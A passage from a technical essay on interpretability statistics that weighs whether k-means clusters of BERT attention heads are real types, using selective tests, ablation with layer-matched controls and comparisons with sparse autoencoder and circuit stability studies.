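When k-means divided 1,000 real memory T cells, all of one type, into five clusters, all ten pairs of clusters differed significantly under the ordinary test and none did under the selective test. With 2,000 cells of five types, both tests gave extremely small p-values for every pair.

### What counts as noise for an attention head

BERT's heads do not fit these assumptions well. Their features are skewed shares with unequal spreads, and each head's shares sum to one. Chen and Witten's test can allow for correlated features if the covariance matrix is known, but here the researcher would have to drop one feature and then estimate the matrix. Heads are probably not independent either, since earlier work cited by Guan and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to function similarly. The test also doesn't account for choosing k from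 a t-SNE plot of the same heads, or for keeping the best of several k-means runs.

A deeper problem is that the standard deviation $\sigma$ could mean two things. It could be the measurement error in a head's average attention, which is tiny after 1,000 texts. The heads then almost certainly have different true means, so the null hypothesis is false for nearly any two clusters. Or it could be the natural variation among heads of one type. This is the meaning needed to ask about types, but nobody knows how large that variation is without already knowing the types.

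The choice of $\sigma$ can decide the result. Suppose 384 heads are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts them in half. By a rough calculation that conditions only on the final clusters, the selective test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis 14% of the time if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the heads, 61% if it is half as large, and 98% if it is a tenth as large. These rejections are correct, because the two halves of the line have different means, but they aren't evidence of a gap between the halves. A selective test is therefore a good check on whether one bell-shaped cloud could explain two clusters, but it doesn't distinguish separate types from a continuum.

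### Why splitting the data does not help

A common remedy for double dipping is to form a hypothesis on one half of the data and test it on the other. This fails for clusters because the heads in the second half have no labels. The researcher has to assign each head to a cluster, usually the one with the nearest centre, using the same features that the test then compares.

Clustering half the data and testing the other half can still give a false positive. Clustering 74 of the 149 draws from a bell curve puts the border between clusters near the mean. The other 75 draws are then assigned to a side by their own values, so a t-test comparing the two sides gives t of about 11. Chen and Witten ran 2,000 simulations of 100 points with no clusters, labelling each point in the second half by its three nearest neighbours in the first, and the p-values were still much too small. Hivert and colleagues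 describe an earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues, that splits the data and also corrects for how the second half was labelled.

Splitting the texts instead of the heads doesn't solve the problem either. Every head has a label before the test begins, so measurement error can't create a difference. But a head's average attention hardly changes from one half of the texts to the other, so two groups made by dividing a continuum would differ on both sets of texts.

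Splitting the heads does work for the dip test described above, because that test measures a dip between two peaks instead of a difference in means. Cutting a single-peaked distribution at a border chosen in advance doesn't create a dip.

### Single features and several clusters

A researcher may also want to know which features separate two clusters. Hivert and colleagues adapted the selective test to this question by moving the clusters along one feature at a time and repeating the clustering many times to see when it changes. The test loses power if a third cluster lies between the two, since they can't move closer without mixing with it. In that case, Hivert and colleagues test each neighbouring pair along the feature and combine the p-values. On 333 penguins of three species, this combined test found 7 of 12 differences significant, the simpler version found 6, and the dip test found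 2. An ordinary t-test, which doesn't correct for the clustering, found 11. Most of these were probably real, because the clusters closely matched the species, so the tests that do correct for it probably missed some real differences.

Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, allow the features to be correlated, which suits attention shares better. When their test moves two clusters along one feature, it also moves them along the correlated features. They simulated 1,500 data sets with ten features, every pair correlated at 0.4, and two real groups that differed only in the first and last features. K-means clusters also appeared to differ on the features in between, where ordinary tests gave p-values that were far too small. The selective p-values for those features were evenly spread, as they should be when the groups don't differ.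 Likewise, two types of head in BERT could differ in their attention to the separator but only appear to differ in their attention to the comma.

Four clusters give six pairs to compare, and the simplest correction multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six. Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, note that this correction becomes more conservative as the number of clusters grows. They instead test the single hypothesis that all the clusters have the same mean. Their test combines the differences between all the centres into one length and compares it with a $\chi$ distribution with $q(k-1)$ degrees of freedom, again restricted to values that leave the k-means result unchanged. BERT's four types ($k=4$) in 20 dimensions ($q=20$) give 60 degrees of freedom.

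Yun and He also cover cases where $\sigma$ is unknown and some where the researcher chooses the pair after seeing the clusters, for example by picking the two closest. This would be useful for BERT, where the borders in doubt are between dense, dense-and-vertical and vertical heads. The test of all four clusters together would provide little evidence about those borders, because the diagonal heads alone could lead it to reject the null hypothesis.

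## Evidence from ablation, other features and other models

Statistical tests on BERT's 21 features can show how the heads are distributed, but not what they do. If the four types are functional kinds, knowing a head's type should help predict its role in the model better than its measurements alone do. The most direct way to look for such a role is ablation, which means removing or overwriting some heads and observing what the model can no longer do.

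### Removing one type at a time

Guan and colleagues tested the types on SQuAD, the question-answering data they had also used to compute the features. In some experiments, they set all the attention weights of one type of head to zero, which silences those heads. In others, they replaced the weights with $1/L$, so that every token attends equally to all $L$ tokens. They did not retrain the model after either change. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

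| Type changed | Weights set to zero | Weights set to $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.85 | 82.85 |
| Dense | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 81.42 | 53.17 |

The model can hardly answer any questions after its diagonal heads are removed. Guan and colleagues conclude that diagonal heads are vital and vertical heads are insignificant. The conclusion about vertical heads is less secure, because there are only about half as many of them as dense heads. Accuracy falls by an average of about 0.03 points for each vertical or dense head removed, compared with 0.07 for each dense-and-vertical head and 0.77 for each diagonal head.

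The effects of removing each type of head also don't simply add. Removing the vertical heads lowers the score by 1.4 points when the dense-and-vertical heads are in place, but by 16.5 points when those are already gone. The two types may partly serve the same function, so that either can compensate for the loss of the other. We would expect this of neighbouring parts of a continuous range, although it could also be true of two distinct types. A damaged model may also be more fragile in general, since removing the vertical heads after the dense ones also has a larger effect, of 4.6 points.

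For every type of head, making attention uniform does more harm than silencing the head. A silenced head adds nothing to the network, whereas a head with uniform weights adds an average over the whole text, which later layers may never have received from that head. Pomerants and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that some heads attend to boundary tokens when they have nothing to contribute. If vertical heads attend to the separator for this reason, silencing them should do little harm, but making them attend equally to every token could do a lot.

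Guan and colleagues call the attention values of dense heads "trivial" because making them uniform lowers accuracy by less than ten points. This result partly follows from how the type is defined, since dense heads already spread their attention fairly evenly and the substitution therefore changes them least.

A further experiment removed attention either within or between sentences. In each case below, three of the four types lost that attention and only one kept it.

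| Type that keeps the attention | Within sentences | Between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 71.80 | 10.11 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 14.83 | 75.54 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the types have distinct roles. Since each type does well where the other fails, the difference cannot come from one type being larger or more important overall. However, the features measure how far heads attend, and k-means put the heads that attend nearby in the diagonal group. Even if attention distance varied continuously, the short-range heads would still carry most of the information within sentences and the long-range heads most of it between sentences.

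### Unequal importance without separate kinds

Groups cut from a continuum can differ greatly in importance. Suppose the heads lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and removing the head at position $t$ lowers performance by an amount proportional to $(1-t)^3$. Neighbouring heads then matter almost equally. But if k-means cuts the line into four equal parts, the first part accounts for 68% of the total drop, and the others for 25%, 6% and 0.4%. An ablation table would appear to show one vital type of head and one that hardly matters.

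In BERT, dense heads are also mainly in the first layers and vertical heads mainly in the higher ones. Layer was not one of the 21 features used for clustering, so this difference is additional evidence for the types. But it would also appear if attention changed gradually with depth without forming distinct types. Depth also complicates the ablations, because damage to an early layer affects all the later ones.

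*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* shows how much the choice of layers can matter. In the study, language models completed symbol patterns such as AAABAAA. It compared repetition heads, which favour symbols that recur, with novelty heads, which favour the symbol that occurs only once. Across 17 models, removing repetition heads generally did more damage than removing the same number of random heads, and removing novelty heads did less. The study did not match the random heads by layer.

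In a later test on one model, Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers removed 130 repetition heads and 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15, reversing the earlier order. This test used a different selection of novelty heads, so layer may not fully explain the reversal, but ranking head types without controlling for layer is clearly unreliable.

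### Controls matched for size and layer

A fairer experiment compares each type with random groups with the same number of heads from each layer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning. They tested a reasoning model with 1,920 heads on 32 mathematics problems, running each problem 16 times.

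| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but removing random heads lost 27 points, compared with 36 for receiver heads. About three quarters of the damage therefore came from losing that many heads in those layers, whatever their type. Without the control, all 36 points would have seemed to be due to the receiver heads.

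Matching is not always possible. In some late layers, receiver heads were a majority, so Bogdan and colleagues had to let the two groups overlap. The same problem arises in BERT-large, which has 16 heads per layer, wherever more than eight are of one type. This is most likely in the first layers, where dense heads are concentrated.

Damage also need not grow in proportion to the number of heads removed. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing a few selected heads improved a code model's predictions, but zeroing more than a certain number made accuracy collapse. Accuracy declined more gradually when random heads were removed. For BERT, it would therefore help to compare the curves after removing 10, 25 and then 51 heads of each type, stopping at 51 because the smallest type has only that many.

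A type of head may have a function even if removing it does no more damage than removing control heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared heads that seemed to help with ambiguous words with baseline heads in two language models. Removing the target heads did more damage overall, but in the larger model the extra damage was very small and mostly disappeared by the final layers. The authors suggest that the functions of individual heads overlap, so other heads can compensate for those removed.

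### Testing the border and the label

Matched controls can show that diagonal heads matter more than other heads in the same layers, but not that they are a separate kind, because heads at the extreme end of a continuum could also matter more than the others. Heads near a border between types are the most informative about whether the types are separate.

Heads close to the border between two clusters, but on opposite sides, have different labels despite having similar positions on the line between the cluster centres. If the border separates functional kinds, the effect of ablating a head should jump there. If function varies continuously, the effect should change smoothly. The heads compared should also be similar on the remaining features. A smooth change would count more against this border than against kinds in general, because kinds that overlap in the feature space would also blur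 the jump.

Single heads are hard to test this way. SQuAD's development set has 10,570 questions. If removing one head changes whether the answer is correct for 1% of them, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.1 points, more than three times the average accuracy lost per dense head removed. The researcher would have to remove small sets of heads from each side of the border, or use a finer measure such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

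A regression can use all the heads at once. Let $y_i$ be the damage from removing head $i$, $x_i$ its features, $\ell_i$ its layer and $c(i)$ its cluster:

$$y_i=f(x_i)+g(\ell_i)+\gamma_{c(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how damage varies with the features and the layer, $\gamma_{c(i)}$ is the extra effect of belonging to a cluster, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If the cluster labels only summarise the features, adding $\gamma$ should not improve predictions for heads left out of the fit.

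This works only if $f$ is flexible enough. Suppose the heads lie evenly along a line and the damage at position $t$ is $t^2$. A linear function of $t$ explains 94% of the variation in damage, and adding labels for the four quarters of the line explains about 70% of the rest, even though the heads don't fall into distinct kinds. The labels help because they partly capture the curvature that the linear function misses.

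One remedy is to divide the same feature space along other boundaries and test whether the resulting labels help as much as the k-means labels. If the heads form a continuum, many other divisions would help about as much. BERT's 384 heads are also too few to fit a flexible function of 20 free features, so $f$ would have to use only the main directions of variation.

### How features can build in the answer

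The choice of features limits all these tests, because it determines which differences between heads the researcher can see. Guan and colleagues and Pomerants and colleagues both designed features around patterns that people had already seen. For example, Pomerants and colleagues say they include attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, because it is useful for separating head behaviours. They say context sensitivity helps to distinguish amino-acid-biased heads from fixed-position heads, which can otherwise score alike.

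Pomerants and colleagues chose some features partly because they separate the groups that k-means later returned. They acknowledge that their manually defined measures introduce bias and could miss other behaviours, and suggest automated discovery as a remedy.

Even plain attention weights can make heads appear to form groups. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its score for the first exceeds its score for the second by $s$. The softmax gives the first token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If heads are spread evenly from $s=-6$ to $s=6$, 63% of them have a weight below 0.1 or above 0.9. The weights crowd near 0 and 1 even though the score differences are evenly spread, so whether a researcher finds two groups depends on which of these they cluster.

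Designing a measurement around a known pattern is defensible despite the charge of circularity, because a researcher who wants to find induction heads has to measure induction. A long list of neutral measurements could hide the relevant difference among irrelevant ones. With a measurement designed for a known pattern, researchers can classify thousands of heads without human labels, count how many show the pattern, and locate them in the model. They can also discover that a supposed pattern is rare or that many heads fall between two patterns.

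Agreement with the human descriptions then shows that the measurement works, but it is not an independent discovery of the patterns.

Pomerants and colleagues separately estimated how strongly each group of heads directly influences ESM-3's output. The average scores were 40.9 for induction heads, 8.5 for amino-acid-biased heads and 2.6 for relative-position heads. This measure was not among the nine clustering features, although some of those features also measured a head's output. The scores are better evidence that induction heads have a distinct role than a difference in induction scores is, but group averages cannot show where the boundary between induction heads and other heads lies.

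A simple check for BERT would be to repeat the clustering with 8 or 32 distance windows, with distances in tokens, with rescaled features, and without the comma and full stop. Cross-tables would show which types remain. If the vertical type appeared only with one scaling, it would be hard to call it a kind of head.

### Learned features

Another approach is to let a neural network learn the features. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* presents AP-MAE, which treats each attention table as an image. It works as follows:

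1. Take the attention table for a text of 256 tokens and divide it into patches of 32 by 32 weights.
2. Hide half the patches and train an image model to reconstruct them from the rest.
3. After training, use the model's internal summary of a table, a vector of 512 numbers, as its features.

To fill in the hidden patches, the network has to learn which patterns are common without being told what they are. The researchers trained it on 72 million tables from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. For each head separately, they then reduced the summaries to eight dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. Each cluster is therefore a group of patterns that one head produces on different inputs, not a type of head.

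Diagonal and vertical patterns appeared among the clusters even though no feature specifically measured them, which supports the older descriptions more strongly than the BERT clustering does. The researchers also found square structures that they had not seen described before, so a feature list based on earlier work would not have included them. When they gave the models random tokens, few clear patterns remained and the squares disappeared, so the heads do not produce squares on every input.

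A classifier given only the cluster that each head's attention table fell into could predict whether the model's next token was correct. It was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task, on samples that were half correct and half incorrect. This accuracy is modest, but it shows that the clusters contain some information about the model's performance.

Learned features still reflect human choices. The researchers took logarithms of the weights because the network otherwise reconstructed the hidden patches badly. They trained only on tables from correct predictions and judged the clusters by looking at examples. AP-MAE also treats each table as a whole picture, and it put similar square structures in separate clusters when their scales differed. Using UMAP before clustering adds the distortions that de Bodt and colleagues warn about.

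Researchers could train the same kind of network on BERT's attention tables, average its summaries for each head, and cluster the averages. If a cross-table showed that these clusters closely matched the four original types, the types would not depend on the 21 hand-made features. They could still be divisions of a continuum that both sets of features captured.

### Fine-tuned copies and independent models

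Guan and colleagues repeated their clustering on the pre-trained BERT and on three copies, each fine-tuned for a different task. The head types were distributed similarly across layers in all four versions. Many heads kept their type after fine-tuning, while some in the highest layers changed. This shows that the result holds after moderate changes to the weights. But all four versions share the same pre-training, so they are not independent replications.

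A stricter test is to train the same architecture again from a different random start. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 configurations of small GPT-like models, with 50 training runs for most and five for the largest. The paper compares each head in one model with every head in the same layer of another and finds the one with the most similar attention tables on average. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables are identical, and averages the best match over all the other runs.

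In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers also had the most distinctive heads. In the deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match tended to matter more than others in their layer. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads considerably easier to match.

On a short text, even heads with different attention patterns can have a similarity close to 0.70. In GPT-like models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If one head spreads its attention evenly over those tokens and another attends only to the first token, their attention tables have a cosine similarity of 0.68 for a text of five tokens, although one pattern is dense and the other vertical. For 50 tokens, the similarity is 0.30. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found much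 lower stability with longer prompts.

The method lets several heads in one model match the same head in another. A high score therefore means a similar head exists in the other model, not that both models have the same number of such heads. The results come from GPT-like models and may not carry over to BERT. If they do, the dense-and-vertical type is most at risk, because most of its heads are in the middle layers.

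### Recurring profiles and recurring partitions

The published evidence mostly concerns whether profiles recur, that is, whether different models have clusters with similar averages. But the claim that heads come in four types requires a recurring partition, in which different models' heads divide into the same number of groups, with borders in the same places.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* scored heads by how closely their outputs resembled recordings of human brain activity during the pattern task. It then described each of the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B by its attention to the seven visible symbols in eight kinds of pattern, and found clusters of seven, nine and four heads. The average of the seven-head cluster became the repetition template, and the average of the nine-head cluster became the novelty template.

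They then clustered the top 20 heads of each of the 17 models separately and compared the averages of the three largest clusters with the templates. A novelty-like profile, with a correlation of at least 0.50, appeared in all 17 models, and a repetition-like one in 13. But the number of clusters ranged from 3 to 13, so the models had no common division of the heads.

The recurrence is also less surprising than it seems. On average, 46.7% of a model's heads matched the novelty template, so even 20 random heads would usually include several. In Llama-3.1-70B, how well a head matched one template had a correlation of −0.83 with how well it matched the other, so the two profiles look more like opposite ends of a scale than two unrelated types. Of the 17 models, 16 belong to the Llama and Qwen families or derive from them, so the models are not independent cases.

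Even when both methods found a profile, they did not always agree on which heads had it. The researchers compared the 20 heads that best matched each template with the most similar independent cluster. The average Jaccard overlap was about 0.74 for both profiles, and the two sets were identical in only 4 of the 17 models.

The three clusters in ESM-3 and ESM-C come closer to a recurring partition, since both models have the same number of clusters with similar profiles. However, Pomerants and colleagues used the same features for both models and chose k = 3 partly because the clusters were easier to interpret, so the matching number is weak evidence.

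A stricter test of BERT's types could use MultiBERTs, a published set of smaller BERT models trained from different random starts. The researcher would compute the 21 features for two of these models and cluster each model's heads separately. They would then assign every head in the second model to the nearest centre from the first, and compare this assignment with the second model's own clusters, using a cross-table and the adjusted Rand index. Both groupings cover the second model's heads, so the researcher wouldn't need to match heads between models. They would still need to compare the result with null data fitted to each model.

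## The same checks on other unsupervised findings about neural networks

Researchers also look for structure without labelled examples when they train sparse autoencoders or search for circuits. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to carry out a task. The features and circuits researchers find depend on settings, as clusters do, and most of the checks for clusters have counterparts for them.

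| Check | Clusters of heads | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the fit | New sample of heads | New random seed | New sample of prompts |
| Change a setting | Number of clusters | Dictionary size | Scoring method or cut-off |
| Compare with a null | Data without clusters | Model with random weights | Repeated runs on the same kind of input |
| Look outside the fit | Ablation | Effect on the model's predictions | Accuracy on other inputs |

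### Features that change with the random seed

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a vector $x$ of activations, which has 768 numbers in some small models. A sparse autoencoder converts it into a longer list of feature values $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ outputs no negative values, and in a trained autoencoder most of its outputs are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping few features active. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and describe what those texts have in common.

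Some hoped this would produce a list of the features a model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, for the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

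Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

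These percentages are still far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so unrelated dictionaries would share practically no features.

Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

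Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. Overlap was also lower for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest feature values than for those that penalise the total activity. This may be why an earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, even though the seed also changed the training samples.

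*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the method. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information relevant to reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

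Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features reflect a reproducible low-dimensional space, which each training run divides up differently. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another contains

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so all three features would count as unshared. Low overlap can therefore mean that the individual features are arbitrary even though the space they span is not.

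### Features that change with dictionary size

Dictionary size has much the same role as k. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. Each doubling reduced the squared error, by 18% the first time and 6% the last, so the error did not indicate a correct size.

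A larger dictionary can split a feature into subtypes. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three more specific ones. If larger dictionaries did nothing else, choosing a size would only mean choosing a level of detail. To test this, Leask and colleagues added individual features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in error. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they carried new information. More similar features tended to increase it, because the autoencoder then represented the same thing twice.

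Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of those 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, but the larger one's was only 0.29 higher.

Large dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training rewards this because it keeps fewer features active, even if colour and shape are independent in the model. Each new feature then combines several old ones, much as new clusters can mix members of several old clusters when k rises.

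To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the basic features, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

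### Autoencoders trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared autoencoders for trained models with autoencoders for models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- a version that replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
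- a similar version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input;
- the model's actual starting weights, before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model read texts that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

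The noise version scored near chance, but in many settings, especially with larger models, the three versions with random weights scored about as well as the trained model. If Heap and colleagues had used only the noise version as a control, the scores would have looked like good evidence of learned features. Shuffled attention features have the same weakness when used as null data for BERT.

A model with random weights still receives real text and represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

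Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so the explanation scores did not reflect a real difference between them. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders have found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

The same control would be useful for attention heads. A researcher could randomise BERT's weights while keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, compute the same 21 features and cluster the heads. If the same four types appeared, they would come from the architecture and the text rather than from training. BERT's initial weights, before any training, would be a weaker control because they are so small that the heads would probably all spread their attention fairly evenly.

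### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit consists of edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. To score an edge $e$, a researcher runs the model on a prompt $x$, replaces what the edge carries with its value for an altered prompt $x'$, and measures the change in the output:

$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $M_e$ is the value the edge carries and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference in score between the right and the wrong answer. The researcher averages each edge's scores over many prompts and keeps the most important edges. Exact edge scores are slow to compute, so most studies use approximations.

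Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's score varies across prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of the exact score was often about half the mean. With a common approximation of the score, it was often larger than the mean.

They then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, for three language models and three tasks. The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. This is surprising because a new data set of the same size should change an average score about as much as a bootstrap sample does. Differences in the size or construction of the data sets may explain part of the gap.

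The choice of method also mattered. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, so the difference in size explains only part of the disagreement. Both circuits still matched the full model's answer on about 80% of inputs.

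Méloux and colleagues describe two possible causes of such instability, but their measurements do not distinguish between them. There may be too few prompts to estimate the scores well, which more data would fix. Or several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not identify a single correct one.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. It used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and must predict D. The conditions differed only in how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed condition. Three independent searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

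The table gives results for the four larger models. The first two columns of numbers show the average Jaccard overlap between two circuits from the same frequency band and between two from different bands. The last two show the gain in accuracy when Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to those common to all five.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
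|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, the overlap between bands was 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 from repeating the search within a band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that rare and common words use different circuits. Edges that seemed specific to one band also helped almost as much on the others. In all four models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

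A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. They first confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. Their method then detected the difference in both structure and function. The main experiment could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not test for specialisation at particular token positions.

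### Two definitions of an induction head

Bayat Makou and colleagues also assigned roles to all 1,088 heads in their five models. They used thresholds instead of clustering, so they didn't have to choose k, but choosing cut-offs and definitions raises a similar problem. Their main definition of an induction head requires more than 15% of the head's attention to go to the previous occurrence of the current token. The usual definition concerns attention to the token just after that occurrence, which in this task is the answer.

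Switching to the usual definition left 86.9% of the role labels unchanged, which sounds reassuring. But the percentages they report imply that only about 27 heads counted as induction heads under the main definition, while 100 passed the threshold under the usual one. If these two sets had no heads in common and every other label matched, the agreement would still be 961 out of 1,088, or 88.3%. So the reported 86.9% is compatible with no overlap at all between the two sets of induction heads. Even if the smaller set lay entirely within the larger, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.27. (The comparison is approximate, because the main definition also requires one pattern to dominate and the count of 100 does not.)

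Halving or doubling the cut-offs also changed between 7% and 35% of the labels, but some broader conclusions were more robust. Heads that mainly attend to the first token were under-represented in the shared part of the circuits at every cut-off tested. Induction heads were over-represented there in the three largest models under both definitions. As with clusters, a claim about a group of heads can hold even when it is uncertain which heads belong to it.

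### Where the comparison with clustering fails

K-means assigns each head to exactly one group, but a dictionary can have dozens of features active for a single token. The adjusted Rand index therefore does not apply to dictionaries, and researchers have to match individual features instead. A larger dictionary can also capture information that a smaller one leaves out, whereas adding a fifth cluster only regroups the same heads.

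Changing the seed is also a narrower test than resampling. Paulo and Belrose kept the data fixed, so their result concerns different solutions for the same data, not variation between samples. Resampling would have a clearer meaning for autoencoders and circuits than for heads, because there are always more texts to draw on, while BERT-large has only 384 heads.

Disagreement also has different consequences for clusters and circuits. If heads fall into four separate groups, two quite different partitions into four can't both match those groups. But a model can have redundant connections, so two circuits with few edges in common can both perform a task. Low overlap therefore shows that a circuit isn't the only one, though it may still be sufficient for the task.

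### A protocol for reporting clusters of heads

The following steps would let readers judge a claim about types of attention head.

1. **State the claim.** Say whether the groups are a convenient partition, separate dense regions or kinds with different functions. A convenient partition mainly needs steps 2, 3 and 7, while the stronger claims need the rest. This rules out moving from a weak claim to a strong one once the results are in.

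2. **Fix the features and the range of k in advance.** Publish the list of features, their scaling, the values of k and the rule for choosing among them before clustering. If the work began as exploration, repeat the final procedure unchanged on another model. This rules out choosing the features or k because the groups looked right, although the features may still favour patterns that researchers already knew.

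3. **Report stability for every k, with null values.** State what was resampled and how many random starts each fit used. Give the average agreement between pairs of fits, the score of each cluster, and the same figures for several kinds of null data. This can rule out a partition that depends on a few heads or a lucky start, or that is no more stable than one of data without clusters. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a minimum. A fixed minimum would not work for clusters, because data without any can also give high agreement.

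4. **Report agreement across algorithms.** Give cross-tables for k-means, a Gaussian mixture with its covariance type, and a density-based method. Start the mixture from random positions, not from the k-means result. This can rule out groups that appear only because k-means favours compact clusters, but not a continuum that every method cuts in the same place.

5. **Show the boundary cases.** For each head, divide the distance to its own centre by the distance to the next nearest. A ratio near 1 means that the head lies close to a border. Plot these ratios beside those for null data, and show heatmaps of the heads nearest each border as well as typical ones. Many heads near a border would rule out a clear gap there.

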